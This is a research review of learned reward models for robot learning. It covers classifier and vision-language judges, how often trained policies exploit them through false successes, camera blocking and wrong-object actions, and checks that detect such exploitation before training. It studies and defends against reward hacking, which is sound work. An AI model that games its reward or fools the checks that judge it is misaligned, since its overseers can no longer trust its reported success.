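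The team tested four methods on a real arm, with 80 success images per task and one to four hours of practice. The person answered 25 queries for pushing the mug, 50 for draping the cloth and 75 for placing a book in an empty slot on a shelf. Each success rate comes from 10 trials.

| Task | Frozen classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
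| Bookshelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The gap between 0 out of 30 and 30 out of 30 is too large to be chance variation between trials. The intermediate figures are much less certain. For example, 6 successes in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. The table also omits variation between training runs, which was considerable for RAQ and VICE in simulation.

On the pushing task, VICE, which uses the policy's behaviour as negatives, had a 0% success rate. VICE-RAQ also asks a person whether high-scoring states are successes, and 25 answers raised the rate to 100%. The queries were meant to catch false positives, but a "no" has no effect because the state is already a negative. They can help only by finding more true successes. Uncaught false successes are therefore a poor explanation for VICE's failure at pushing. It probably had too few success examples or was treating its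 own successes as failures.

### Fewer false successes, or a smoother reward?

Neither study reports how often its classifier scored a failure as a success while the policy was training. They report distances and success rates, which can't distinguish a policy that exploits its reward from one that learns nothing.

The true-reward comparison suggests that much of the gain came from smoothness. For the ant under the ALL query, replacing the frozen classifier with a perfectly correct reward reduced the average final distance from 2.71 to 1.61, and VICE reduced it to 0.64. Correctness alone therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. This split is rough, because results with the true reward varied a great deal between runs and correctness may be worth more when the reward is also smooth. The 2019 simulations also suggest that smoothness matters. VICE and VICE-RAQ solved mug pushing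 in all five runs, while the sparse true reward succeeded in only some. When the task was picking up a tennis ball, the sparse true reward and the frozen classifier both failed in most runs.

Mixup gives more direct evidence. It trains the classifier on blends of two images, $\lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j$, with the labels blended in the same proportion, so that the score changes gradually between failure and success. The 2019 team used it because an ordinary network often switches abruptly between labels, which gives the policy a nearly sparse reward. Mixup requires no extra labelling and was not designed to find false positives. It greatly improved performance on door opening and ball picking but slightly reduced it on pushing.

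On the pusher task, the policy trained with VICE performed about as well as one trained with the hand-written distance reward, which is both smooth and correct. This suggests that little exploitation remained, because a policy that was still reaching many false successes should have done worse. But this is one simulated task with 10,000 success examples, and it can't show that the frozen classifier failed because of exploitation.

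Retraining the classifier on the policy's behaviour produces a much better reward than freezing it after it has seen only random failures. There is also a good mathematical reason to expect that retraining will make exploits lose their value, but it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from this. Researchers could find out fairly easily in simulation by recording the classifier's score alongside the true outcome throughout training.

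### Successes labelled as failures

VICE labels everything the policy does as a failure. These labels are nearly all correct at the start, when the policy almost never succeeds, but more of them are wrong as it improves. In the mug example, once the policy's outcomes match the success images (99% correct, 1% tilted), the ideal discriminator can't distinguish the two sets of images. It gives every image 0.5, so a correct placement no longer scores higher than a tilted mug. The ideal discriminator still discourages a return to tilting, because the score for tilted mugs would fall if the policy began to produce more of them.

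Real discriminators can do worse than 0.5. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) analyses this problem in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an earlier method that trains a discriminator to separate an expert's behaviour from the policy's. Once the policy becomes competent, its behaviour no longer differs from the expert's in any relevant way, so the discriminator starts to rely on irrelevant differences, such as the lighting. It can then separate the two perfectly and give the policy a low reward whatever the policy does. The risk should be greatest with few success examples, because a discriminator can memorise 80 photographs and reject everything else.

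Even an ideal discriminator may change the task. Suppose half of the success images show a book in the left slot and half in the right, and the policy always uses the left. The left slot then scores 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or about 0.33, and the right slot scores 1. The reward therefore pushes the policy towards the right slot, even though both placements are equally good.

This follows from a gap in the information that success examples provide. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, write the probability that a state solves the task as

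$$p(e=1\mid s) = \frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(e=1),$$

where $p_U$ describes the states that the user visited. The success examples reveal only the numerator. A person tidying a room might put most things on a shelf at eye level, while a robot mostly reaches the bottom shelf. If the learning algorithm assumes that the person visited states as often as the robot does, it will conclude that high shelves are more satisfactory than low ones. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that VICE needs this assumption to maximise the probability of success, and that earlier work did not state it. Fu and colleagues had acknowledged a related problem in an appendix: their derivation ignores changes in which states the policy visits, so the negatives are biased.

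### Attempts to repair the labels

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which uses an uncertainty-aware classifier, mainly concerns the states on the way to success. A VICE discriminator can push the score of everything the policy has done towards zero, including promising half-finished attempts. In one comparison, VICE learned a reward that favoured being near the goal in x and y coordinates, and the agent got stuck. So retraining on the policy's behaviour doesn't guarantee a reward that guides the policy to success.

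Their classifier scores a state by refitting the network twice, once with the state added to the dataset as a success and once with it added as a failure. The first refit gives a probability of success for that state, and the second gives a probability of failure. The score is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. For a state unlike anything in the data, the network can fit either label easily, so the score is about 0.5. For a state surrounded by known failures, the network cannot easily fit the success label, so the score is low.

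When every state has its own independent parameter, the score has a simple formula. Let $G$ be the number of times a state appears among the success examples and $N$ the number of times the policy has visited it. After adding a success, the fitted probability of success is $(G+1)/(N+G+1)$. After adding a failure, the fitted probability of failure is $(N+1)/(N+G+1)$. Dividing the first by their sum gives

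$$\frac{G+1}{N+G+2}.$$

A state that appears 10 times among the successes scores 0.92 before the policy reaches it, 0.10 after 100 visits and 0.01 after 1,000. Successes are therefore still mislabelled, and after 100 visits this one scores below an unseen state, which gets 0.5. The working version is less extreme because it trains on equal numbers of successes and policy states, and because a network generalises between similar states. But the score of a success still falls as the policy visits it more.

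The formula also rewards novelty, which helps exploration but would be dangerous in a frozen classifier. MURAL can safely give unfamiliar states a score of 0.5 because the score drops once the policy has visited them. It outperformed VICE on seven simulated tasks, including mazes, arm manipulation and a dexterous hand. To speed up scoring, Li and colleagues trained the network so that one small update could replace each refit, which cut the time per state from 15–21 seconds to about 0.01 seconds. They left tests on real robots to future work.

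*Recursive classification.* Eysenbach and colleagues removed the separate reward model. Their classifier $C(s,a)$ predicts whether the policy will succeed at some point in the future, and the policy chooses actions that maximise it. Success examples get the label 1. The label for any other state depends on the classifier's own prediction one step later. If $w = C/(1-C)$ at the next step and $\gamma$ is the discount, the label is

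$$\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}.$$

The ratio $C/(1-C)$ is the estimated probability of future success. The states the policy visits no longer all get the same failure label. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state whose successor has a 0.8 chance of success gets a label of 0.44, which corresponds to a 0.79 chance of success. A state that is very unlikely to lead to success gets a label near 0.

With 200 success examples per task, this method beat VICE and several other baselines on seven simulated manipulation tasks. It was the only one to make progress on picking objects from a bin and hammering a nail. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it converges when the dataset is fixed and each state has its own table entry. In practice the policy keeps adding experience, and they note that a success state's score then falls as the policy visits it more often. On a navigation task with two groups of goal states,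 the policy trained on a fixed dataset went straight to the nearer group, while the one that kept collecting data visited both.

They see some benefit in a policy that reaches many kinds of success, because it will still work if some of the examples turn out to be mislabelled. Reaching many kinds is a drawback if any one success is enough. They also report that the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Removing the reward model still leaves an opportunity for exploitation, because the policy maximises a learned classifier's output.

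*Positive-unlabelled learning.* Xu and Denil address the mislabelling most directly. They treat the policy's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the mixture. The loss from labelling the whole mixture as failures is the sum of the loss on its real failures and the loss on its successes. The user's examples provide an estimate of the loss on successes, so the algorithm can subtract it:

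$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{mixture}} - \eta\,L_{\text{successes}}.$$

Each $L$ is the average loss when the label is "failure". A flexible network can overfit until the right-hand side is negative, which is impossible for a real loss, so the algorithm sets a minimum value for it.

The ideal classifier under this loss outputs $\eta q(s)/u(s)$, capped at 1, where $q(s)$ is the density of the success examples and $u(s)$ is the density of the policy's behaviour. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time and its successes look like the user's. With $\eta = 0.9$, a success correctly scores 1, whereas an ordinary discriminator would give it 0.53. Xu and Denil report large improvements over both GAIL and an ordinary supervised reward model on a standard benchmark and two robot tasks with camera images. They also use the same technique to train a second classifier that recognises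 the states where a reward model is reliable, and they set the reward to zero elsewhere.

Choosing $\eta$ is difficult. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) sets it to 0.5 throughout. That is too low for the example above, where it would reduce the score of a success to 0.56, hardly better than with the ordinary discriminator. If $\eta$ is too high, failures score too well. Early in training, when the mug policy succeeds in 10% of attempts and tilts the mug in 2%, the tilted mug scores 0.05 with $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.25 with $\eta = 0.5$. A policy's success rate may go from nearly zero to nearly one during training, so any fixed value will be wrong for much of it, and estimating the current value requires knowing how often the policy succeeds.

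### What robot builders do now

SERL, the 2024 software package for robot learning, still included VICE as an option. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 instead rely on people to supply or correct the negative examples. Adversarial training has also become one of the remedies for exploitation of reward models that score text.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) comes closest to the active-query idea. It reports that a classifier with up to 95% precision after offline training can still produce many false positives and false negatives once the robot starts learning. Some of these errors may occur because successes are rare, even before the policy starts to exploit the classifier. The system retrains its classifier whenever new corrections of either kind of error arrive. This avoids labelling successes as failures, but somebody has to correct the labels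 during training.

In *PAKT*, an operator collects the classifier's examples before training, about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failures for each task. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a half-inserted part, a part seated at an angle or a memory module touching the wrong slot. The classifier then stays frozen. These examples should work well against errors that a person can anticipate, like the tilted mug, but they offer less protection against states that nobody thought to record.

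Other developers want to avoid collecting any task-specific data. *Robometer* (2026) is a general-purpose reward model for robots. In its reinforcement learning experiments, an attempt ends and is counted as a success once the model's predicted success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues trained policies against Robometer on a simulated drawer task and measured the true outcomes, which the VICE studies had not done. In all five training runs, the robot became better at the task but also more likely to manipulate the wrong object. Training on the true reward increased successes without increasing wrong-object manipulation.

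## How often do robots trained on vision-language reward models learn false success?

A success classifier needs new images for every task. A vision-language model could avoid this, because it can score a video against a sentence such as "close the drawer" without having trained on that drawer. How often the robot then learns false success depends heavily on the model. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots on 40 tasks using only such scores. On a rough reading of the results, policies learned false success on at least 17 of the tasks when trained on GPT-5's scores, and on at most 7 when trained on scores from a model built for the purpose.

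### From video to reward

The simplest way to produce a reward is to prompt an existing model. Schroeder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the previous camera frame, the current frame, the task and its last estimate of progress. GPT-5 wrote a few sentences of reasoning and then a new estimate as a percentage, which became the reward.

Other groups fine-tune a model to provide the reward. SOLE-R1 also writes out its reasoning at every step, but it takes more input: the first frame, several recent frames and its previous estimate. It then outputs a progress score between −100 and 100, which is clipped and rescaled to give the reward. Because a wrong estimate could bias the next one, the previous estimate is sometimes left out during training.

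*Robometer* produces its scores without written reasoning. Small networks on top of a vision-language model estimate the progress at each frame and the probability that the task is complete. A third output, used mainly in training, predicts which of two videos does the task better. In an expert demonstration with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets a progress label of $t/T$, and only the last frame counts as a success. Failed attempts have no natural progress scale, so the model learns from them by ranking the demonstration above the failure, which doesn't require anyone to decide how far the failure got.

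*RoboReward* gives one score from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt. Its developers chose five levels after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, while policies trained on a learned yes-or-no judgement did significantly worse.

None of these models receives the drawer's position or the force on the gripper. They have to infer from camera images whether the gripper is holding an object or just blocking the view of it.

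### Forty tasks learned from scratch

In the SOLE-R1 experiments, robots started with random behaviour in four simulators and on a real arm, with no demonstrations or success labels. The tasks included opening a window, wiping ink off a table and pushing a can next to a cube. A separate check, not used in training, measured whether the robot had really done the task.

Policies trained on rewards from SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies trained on Robometer, RoboReward and the other models that give a score without written reasoning almost never succeeded, except on four tasks in one simulator.

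Success rates alone had not shown why policies failed in the VICE experiments, so Schroeder and colleagues plotted two quantities for each task. *Perceived success* is the highest progress score in an attempt, averaged over attempts. *True success* is the same calculation using the true reward. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy is hacking the reward. If both are low, the failure is *signal-limited*, meaning the scores are correctly low but too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from. A signal-limited robot might hover near an object or keep tapping a handle without moving it.

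With the general-purpose models, the failures were mainly reward hacking, while with SOLE-R1 most of the failed tasks were signal-limited. The rough numbers above are based on these descriptions. GPT-5's policies fell short of 50% success on 33 tasks, so if more than half of those were hacking, it happened on at least 17. SOLE-R1's policies fell short on 16 tasks, so if fewer than half were hacking, it happened on at most 7. These bounds are loose because the plot's boundary between high and low success may not match the 50% cut-off, and because the description of GPT-5's failures also covers the Gemini models.

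The two measures also bias the estimate of hacking in opposite directions. Perceived success uses the peak score, so a single overrated frame can raise it, as with the ANY query, and make hacking look more common than it is. True success counts a can as picked up even if the robot lifts it for a moment and then drops it, which could make hacking look less common.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause:

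| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Goal-like appearance | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Saw a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

If a brief event, such as a latch releasing, happens between two queries to the model, the score stays flat even though the robot has made progress. An incomplete view might also leave it unclear whether a part is fully inserted. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores in such cases, which makes it harder to exploit but also means the robot doesn't get credit for near-misses on the way to success.

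The next two causes push scores up. Goal-like appearance means that something looks right, for example because the gripper is next to the handle, although the robot hasn't pulled it. SOLE-R1's errors of this kind usually stopped at moderate scores. The general-purpose models more often reported outright success against the evidence, for instance by treating an object hidden behind the gripper as lifted. Training can then teach a policy to block the camera, much like the robot hand that fooled OpenAI's human evaluators. Together, these two causes account for 24% of SOLE-R1's failures and 56–60% of the others'. (These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often an attempt ends in false success.)

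The team that ran this comparison also built SOLE-R1, the model that won it. They tried several prompts for the rival models on ten simple tasks and kept the one that worked best, which used only the external camera. The Gemini prompt asked for a conservative estimate in case of doubt, but that evidently wasn't enough. However, SOLE-R1 scored every frame on the real robot, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored only half of them. Such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap between 24 tasks and 7, but an independent replication would be useful.

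The rivals, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are also no longer the newest models. Both date from 2025, so the results don't show how a current model would do. Newer models aren't reliably better at this task, though. In RoboReward's test of 22 models on recorded attempts, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made larger errors than GPT-5, while GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, made smaller errors than GPT-5.

### Why near-misses matter

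SOLE-R1's training data included many failures. Schroeder and colleagues made them by inserting random actions at various points in expert demonstrations in simulation, after which the robot either failed or recovered. They spread the failures evenly over the stages of a task, so the data contained as many cases of a robot dropping an object near the end as of a robot never reaching it.

They then trained a version of the reward model without these failure examples, using only expert videos, some with sections played in reverse to imitate lost progress. Reward hacking increased substantially. Policies found poses that looked like progress, such as hovering near the object or lining up with it, and the model scored these poses too highly.

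The likely reason is that in expert videos, a gripper lined up with a handle almost always goes on to pull it, so the model can predict progress from the alignment alone. Reversing the video doesn't help, because each frame keeps the progress label it had when the video ran forwards. To learn that alignment isn't enough, the model needs examples in which the gripper lines up and then misses, which a robot that is still learning will produce constantly.

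Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *VLAW*, with a different kind of model. Their *world model* generates a video of what would happen if the robot took a given series of actions. They tested it on 50 recorded interactions, 20 of which had failed. A version fine-tuned on expert demonstrations generated a video of success for 11 of the 20 failures. After further training on the policy's own attempts, including failed ones, it did so for only 1. The number of real successes it showed as failures rose from 2 to 4 out of 30.

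Failures are scarce in most robot datasets, so RoboReward creates more by changing the instruction paired with a video and by cutting successful videos short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress if the instruction becomes "place pepper in the shelf", and no progress if it becomes "clean the pot on the stove". Training without either kind of example raised the smaller RoboReward model's average error on the five-point scale from 0.85 to 1.45.

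This is an easy way to train a model to use the instruction. But the frames still show a robot competently doing something, and the SOLE-R1 result suggests that rearranged expert videos are a poor substitute for real failures. RoboReward includes real failures from one robot platform. Training on those without the manufactured examples gave equally good scores on that platform but much worse ones elsewhere, so a model probably needs both.

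### False positives on real robots

*RoboReward* compares learned rewards with rewards from a person who watches each attempt and gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rest of the training was the same, so the difference in success rates is a fair measure of how much reward errors lower performance. The table gives these rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
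|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Google trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 specifically to reason about robots, but on the monkey task, a robot trained with the model's rewards succeeded only one more time in 20 attempts than it did without training.

RoboReward gives three examples of its reward model's errors. In one, the gripper missed the drawer handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot pulled the drawer open, but the model gave it only 2. In the third, the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel at the end, and the model also gave 5. These cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do suggest a cause. When asked to describe the first video, the model named the objects correctly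 but reported that the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. Its description seems to follow how such videos usually end.

False positives do more damage when the same score decides when an attempt is over. *Robometer* tested this with a robot that picked up the right object 20% of the time before training. With Robometer's rewards, success rose to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward's. RoboReward frequently gave its maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it.

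With 20 trials each, the gap between 85% and 55% could still be due to chance. The gap on a two-stage task is more convincing. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, whose false scores also moved the robot on to the second stage too early. Robometer's developers ran this test too. Robots can also learn to act on the wrong object from Robometer's rewards, as in Luo and colleagues' drawer task.

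Both models can train a real robot, yet they achieved almost nothing in the SOLE-R1 experiments. The main difference is probably the starting point. The real robots began with policies that already succeeded in 5% to 20% of attempts, which gave training some real successes to reinforce. SOLE-R1's robots began with random movements, so nearly all their early attempts failed, and each failure was another chance for a false positive.

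### What a stricter threshold costs

One obvious response is to accept only the successes that the model is most confident about. Guo and colleagues did this in VLAW, where a vision-language model judged videos of a robot stacking blocks, opening books and scooping snacks, among other tasks. They checked it against human labels on 40 attempts. When the model simply answered yes or no, the results were:

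| | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 15 | 7 |
| Real failure | 8 | 10 |

Of the 23 attempts the model accepted, 8 (35%) were false successes. Guo and colleagues then required the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8, and they report that false positives fell substantially.

The stricter rule rejects at least the same 7 of the 22 real successes, and probably more, because any attempt with a "yes" probability above 0.8 would also have received a plain yes.

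This trade-off suits VLAW, where the judge filters videos generated by the world model and the policy learns by imitating the accepted ones. Rejecting a success only loses one training example, and the world model can generate more (the team made 500 videos per task in each round). After two rounds, average success over five tasks had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only its real successes. The team didn't test the policy with a lower threshold, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the stricter filter.

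Rejecting some real successes to filter out false positives does more harm in trial-and-error training, because a rejected success earns no reward and a robot that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. False positives that score above the threshold also still earn reward.

### How reliable are these judges now?

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) provides some of the most recent figures, from October. RoboJev is a vision-language model that takes ten frames from an attempt, plus final frames from any other cameras, and outputs the probability that the robot did the task. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) was 95.2% on 268 attempts by a type of robot that featured in its training, and 78.2% on 459 attempts from labs and set-ups that its robot training hadn't covered.

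The probabilities also became less reliable. The average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of success rose from 0.03 to 0.15, so a threshold of 0.8 chosen on one robot may correspond to a quite different success rate on another. The same model without robot-specific training scored 79.4% on the unfamiliar set-ups, slightly better than RoboJev. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model much newer than GPT-5, was also competitive, reaching 93.3% on the familiar robot from only four frames per attempt.

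Even 95% accuracy may be too low for a judge used to train a robot that rarely succeeds. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures, and the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts. At RoboJev's accuracy on the familiar robot, 49% of the attempts the judge accepts would be failures. At RoboJev's accuracy on unfamiliar set-ups, 84% would be failures. If the policy succeeded half the time, the figures would be 5% and 22%. These figures apply before training starts to reinforce failures that the judge accepts as successes.

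Video doesn't always show whether a robot succeeded. Chen also collected 200 videos publicly shared by robot hobbyists and researchers, and in 65 of them a human labeller couldn't tell whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev was right on 93% of the other 135. A policy trained on such footage could learn to end its attempts in ambiguous positions, and a better reward model wouldn't fix that without another camera angle.

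Chen did not use RoboJev to train a policy, so its accuracy figures all come from attempts that nobody had optimised against it. This is typical. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and found little work in robotics on how far a policy can be optimised against a learned judge. Any evidence that a particular judge resists hacking comes from its own developers, and no shared benchmark measures how exploitable each judge is.

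Wan and colleagues propose a test that needs no such benchmark. At each training checkpoint, researchers would show the attempts that the training judge accepted to a panel of judges not used in training. If the panel rejects a growing share of them, the policy is probably exploiting its judge. This test would take few resources to run, but it would miss any error the judges have in common. SOLE-R1, Robometer, RoboReward and VLAW's judge are all fine-tuned from the Qwen3-VL family of models, so a panel made up of them might well accept the same false successes. People would still need to check a sample of the accepted attempts.

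## Why can a reward model pass its accuracy test and still teach the wrong behaviour?

Before trusting a reward model, developers usually check that it scores successes above failures. During training, they check that the policy's success rate rises. Luo and colleagues built an evaluation called CriticHack to test whether these checks are enough. On a drawer-opening task, the reward model passed both checks, but the robot also became much more likely to open the wrong drawer.

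### The drawer experiment

The robot's task is to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, so pulling it is an easy mistake. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record of every drawer's position to sort attempts into three classes. A *success* opens the middle drawer far enough. A *wrong-object failure* leaves the task undone and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. Every other attempt is an *other failure*, and most of these make little progress of any kind. The reward model receives only camera images, so the classes are independent of its scores.

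The robot runs a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of arm movements. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and another 14.1% were wrong-object failures. The team then trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 5,040 attempts per run. In the main runs, the reward was Robometer's success probability for the last of eight frames. The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but the reward was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, up to the required 54 mm.

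The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per policy. Each change has a 95% margin of error of about 3 to 5 points.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's own published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

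Only the reward differed between the main runs and the control, so the reward must be what caused the extra wrong-object failures. A developer watching the success rate would have seen it climb from 17% to 27% and had no reason to worry. (Training on true completion raised success slightly more, but a developer who could measure true completion wouldn't need Robometer.)

The new wrong-object failures mostly replaced other kinds of failure rather than successes. Luo and colleagues found this in a second study, where the starting policy had already trained on learned rewards. They ran the policy on the same test situations before and after further training, and combined the results of five runs. Other kinds of failure became wrong-object failures in 189 cases and successes in 302. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

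The effect also appeared on a real arm with a matching cabinet. The team ran policies trained in simulation without further training, for 120 trials per condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% for the policies trained on Robometer's scores, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer's scores and to 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so it is fairly secure that the Robometer-trained policies made this error more often, but how much more is uncertain.

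### Why the accuracy check passes

A common measure of accuracy is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was a high 0.850. But it was only 0.539, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-object failures, and 0.914 when those were left out.

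As Luo and colleagues point out, the overall figure is an average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. With $n_W$ wrong-object failures and $n_N$ other failures, the overall AUROC is

$$A = \frac{n_W A_W + n_N A_N}{n_W + n_N},$$

where $A_W$ is the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures and $A_N$ is the AUROC for successes against other failures. The starting policy made 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so the weights are 0.17 and 0.83, and $0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914$ gives the 0.850.

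With these weights, readers can learn very little about wrong-object failures from the overall AUROC. It would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every one of them above every success, and 0.93 if it had ranked them all correctly. In the second study, Robometer ranked wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), but its overall AUROC was still 0.813.

A reward model's overall accuracy can also fall during training, even if the model itself doesn't change, because the mix of failures changes. By the end of training on Robometer's scores, wrong-object failures had grown from 17% to about 34% of all failures. If the two component figures stayed the same, this shift alone would lower the overall AUROC from 0.85 to about 0.79.

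To find out why Robometer scores these failures so highly, Luo and colleagues also rescored stored attempts using the same images but a different instruction. With "pick up the cup", the average score fell below 0.02 for every class, so the score depends on the kind of task. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while wrong-object failures, which had opened the top drawer, averaged 0.60. The scores therefore depend on whether the robot opened a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward 8B had the same fault.

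### Why success rises as well

The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that, when optimisation is weak, a class of outcomes becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over everything it competes with. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the average score of these failures should be compared with the average over all attempts.

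For the starting policy, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 on successes, 0.61 on wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Other failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored well above the overall average, so training makes both more common at the expense of other failures. The slightly higher score for successes doesn't prevent wrong-object failures from increasing. By the end of training, the average score had risen to only about 0.46, still well below the starting averages for both classes, which suggests that both could have kept growing.

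Successes can fall when optimisation is strong enough to remove most of the other failures. Luo and colleagues ran a more restricted experiment on the policy from the second study, whose wrong-object failures scored higher on average than its successes (0.70 against 0.63). Training left the network unchanged and only chose among 24 fixed noise inputs. In two runs with GRPO, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. This is over-optimisation in the usual sense, and monitoring the success rate would have caught it. The milder case is harder to notice because the success rate keeps improving.

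Across 26 settings of the restricted experiment, the rank correlation between the changes calculated from the formula and the measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The calculations use the reward gain that training reached, so they explain the results after the fact and do not forecast them. With full training of the network, the formula was usually right about the direction of a change but less reliable about its size. For the main Robometer runs, it gives a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the measured rise was about 10 points. One reason for the gap is that the formula only reweights what the starting policy already does, while full training also produces new behaviour.

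### Predictions made before training

A second task provided a better test, because Luo and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance. The robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that is either blue or nearly the same red. Stacking the decoy is the wrong-object failure. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour. More decoy stacks therefore mean fewer target stacks, so the rule compares these two classes directly.

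Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that cube was red or near-red. The rule therefore implies that training will amplify decoy stacks when the decoy is in that position, but not when the cubes swap places. In the third set-up, the target was in the first position, and training mixed near-red and blue decoys. Stacks made with the blue decoy scored so low that, averaged over both colours, target stacks scored higher than decoy stacks.

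| Placement | Average score, target stacks | Average score, decoy stacks | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.67 | 0.45 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the last two placements, training on Robometer's scores also raised success to 88% and 84%, so how well the same reward model taught the task depended on where the cubes were. Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in every placement.

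The third placement is the most informative. If the policy could respond to each decoy separately, the rule would imply more decoy stacks whenever the decoy was near-red, because those stacks still outscored target stacks. Luo and colleagues correctly predicted the opposite, because the policy had to choose one position for both colours. The first two results are less surprising, since the policy favoured the higher-scoring cube in both.

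### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a four-step check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

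The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. On the real robot's starting attempts, Robometer's scores averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have detected the problem there too.

The procedure gave the right answer in all nine studies in which the team fully trained a policy, and it did so before training in seven of them, but the studies cover only two tasks and mostly one reward model. Step 4 also requires a difficult judgement. In the second stacking placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawer task would have flagged a reward model that turned out to be harmless. That comparison would have raised the same false alarm in the third placement. Choosing the right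 comparison depends on knowing how the policy picks its cube, which could be much harder to work out for a general-purpose robot.

A more basic limit is that someone has to name the bad outcome in advance. Luo and colleagues were looking for wrong-object failures. If the policy had learned to block the camera, those attempts would have counted as other failures, and that class's low average score could have hidden them. An easy precaution would be to watch the highest-scoring failures of any kind, because the rule applies to any group of attempts that scores well above average.

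### Repairing the reward by putting objects back

When the check finds a problem, stopping training early doesn't fully solve it. In the second study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after 10 iterations, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose over these checkpoints, so stopping early reduces the harm but gives up some of the gain in success.

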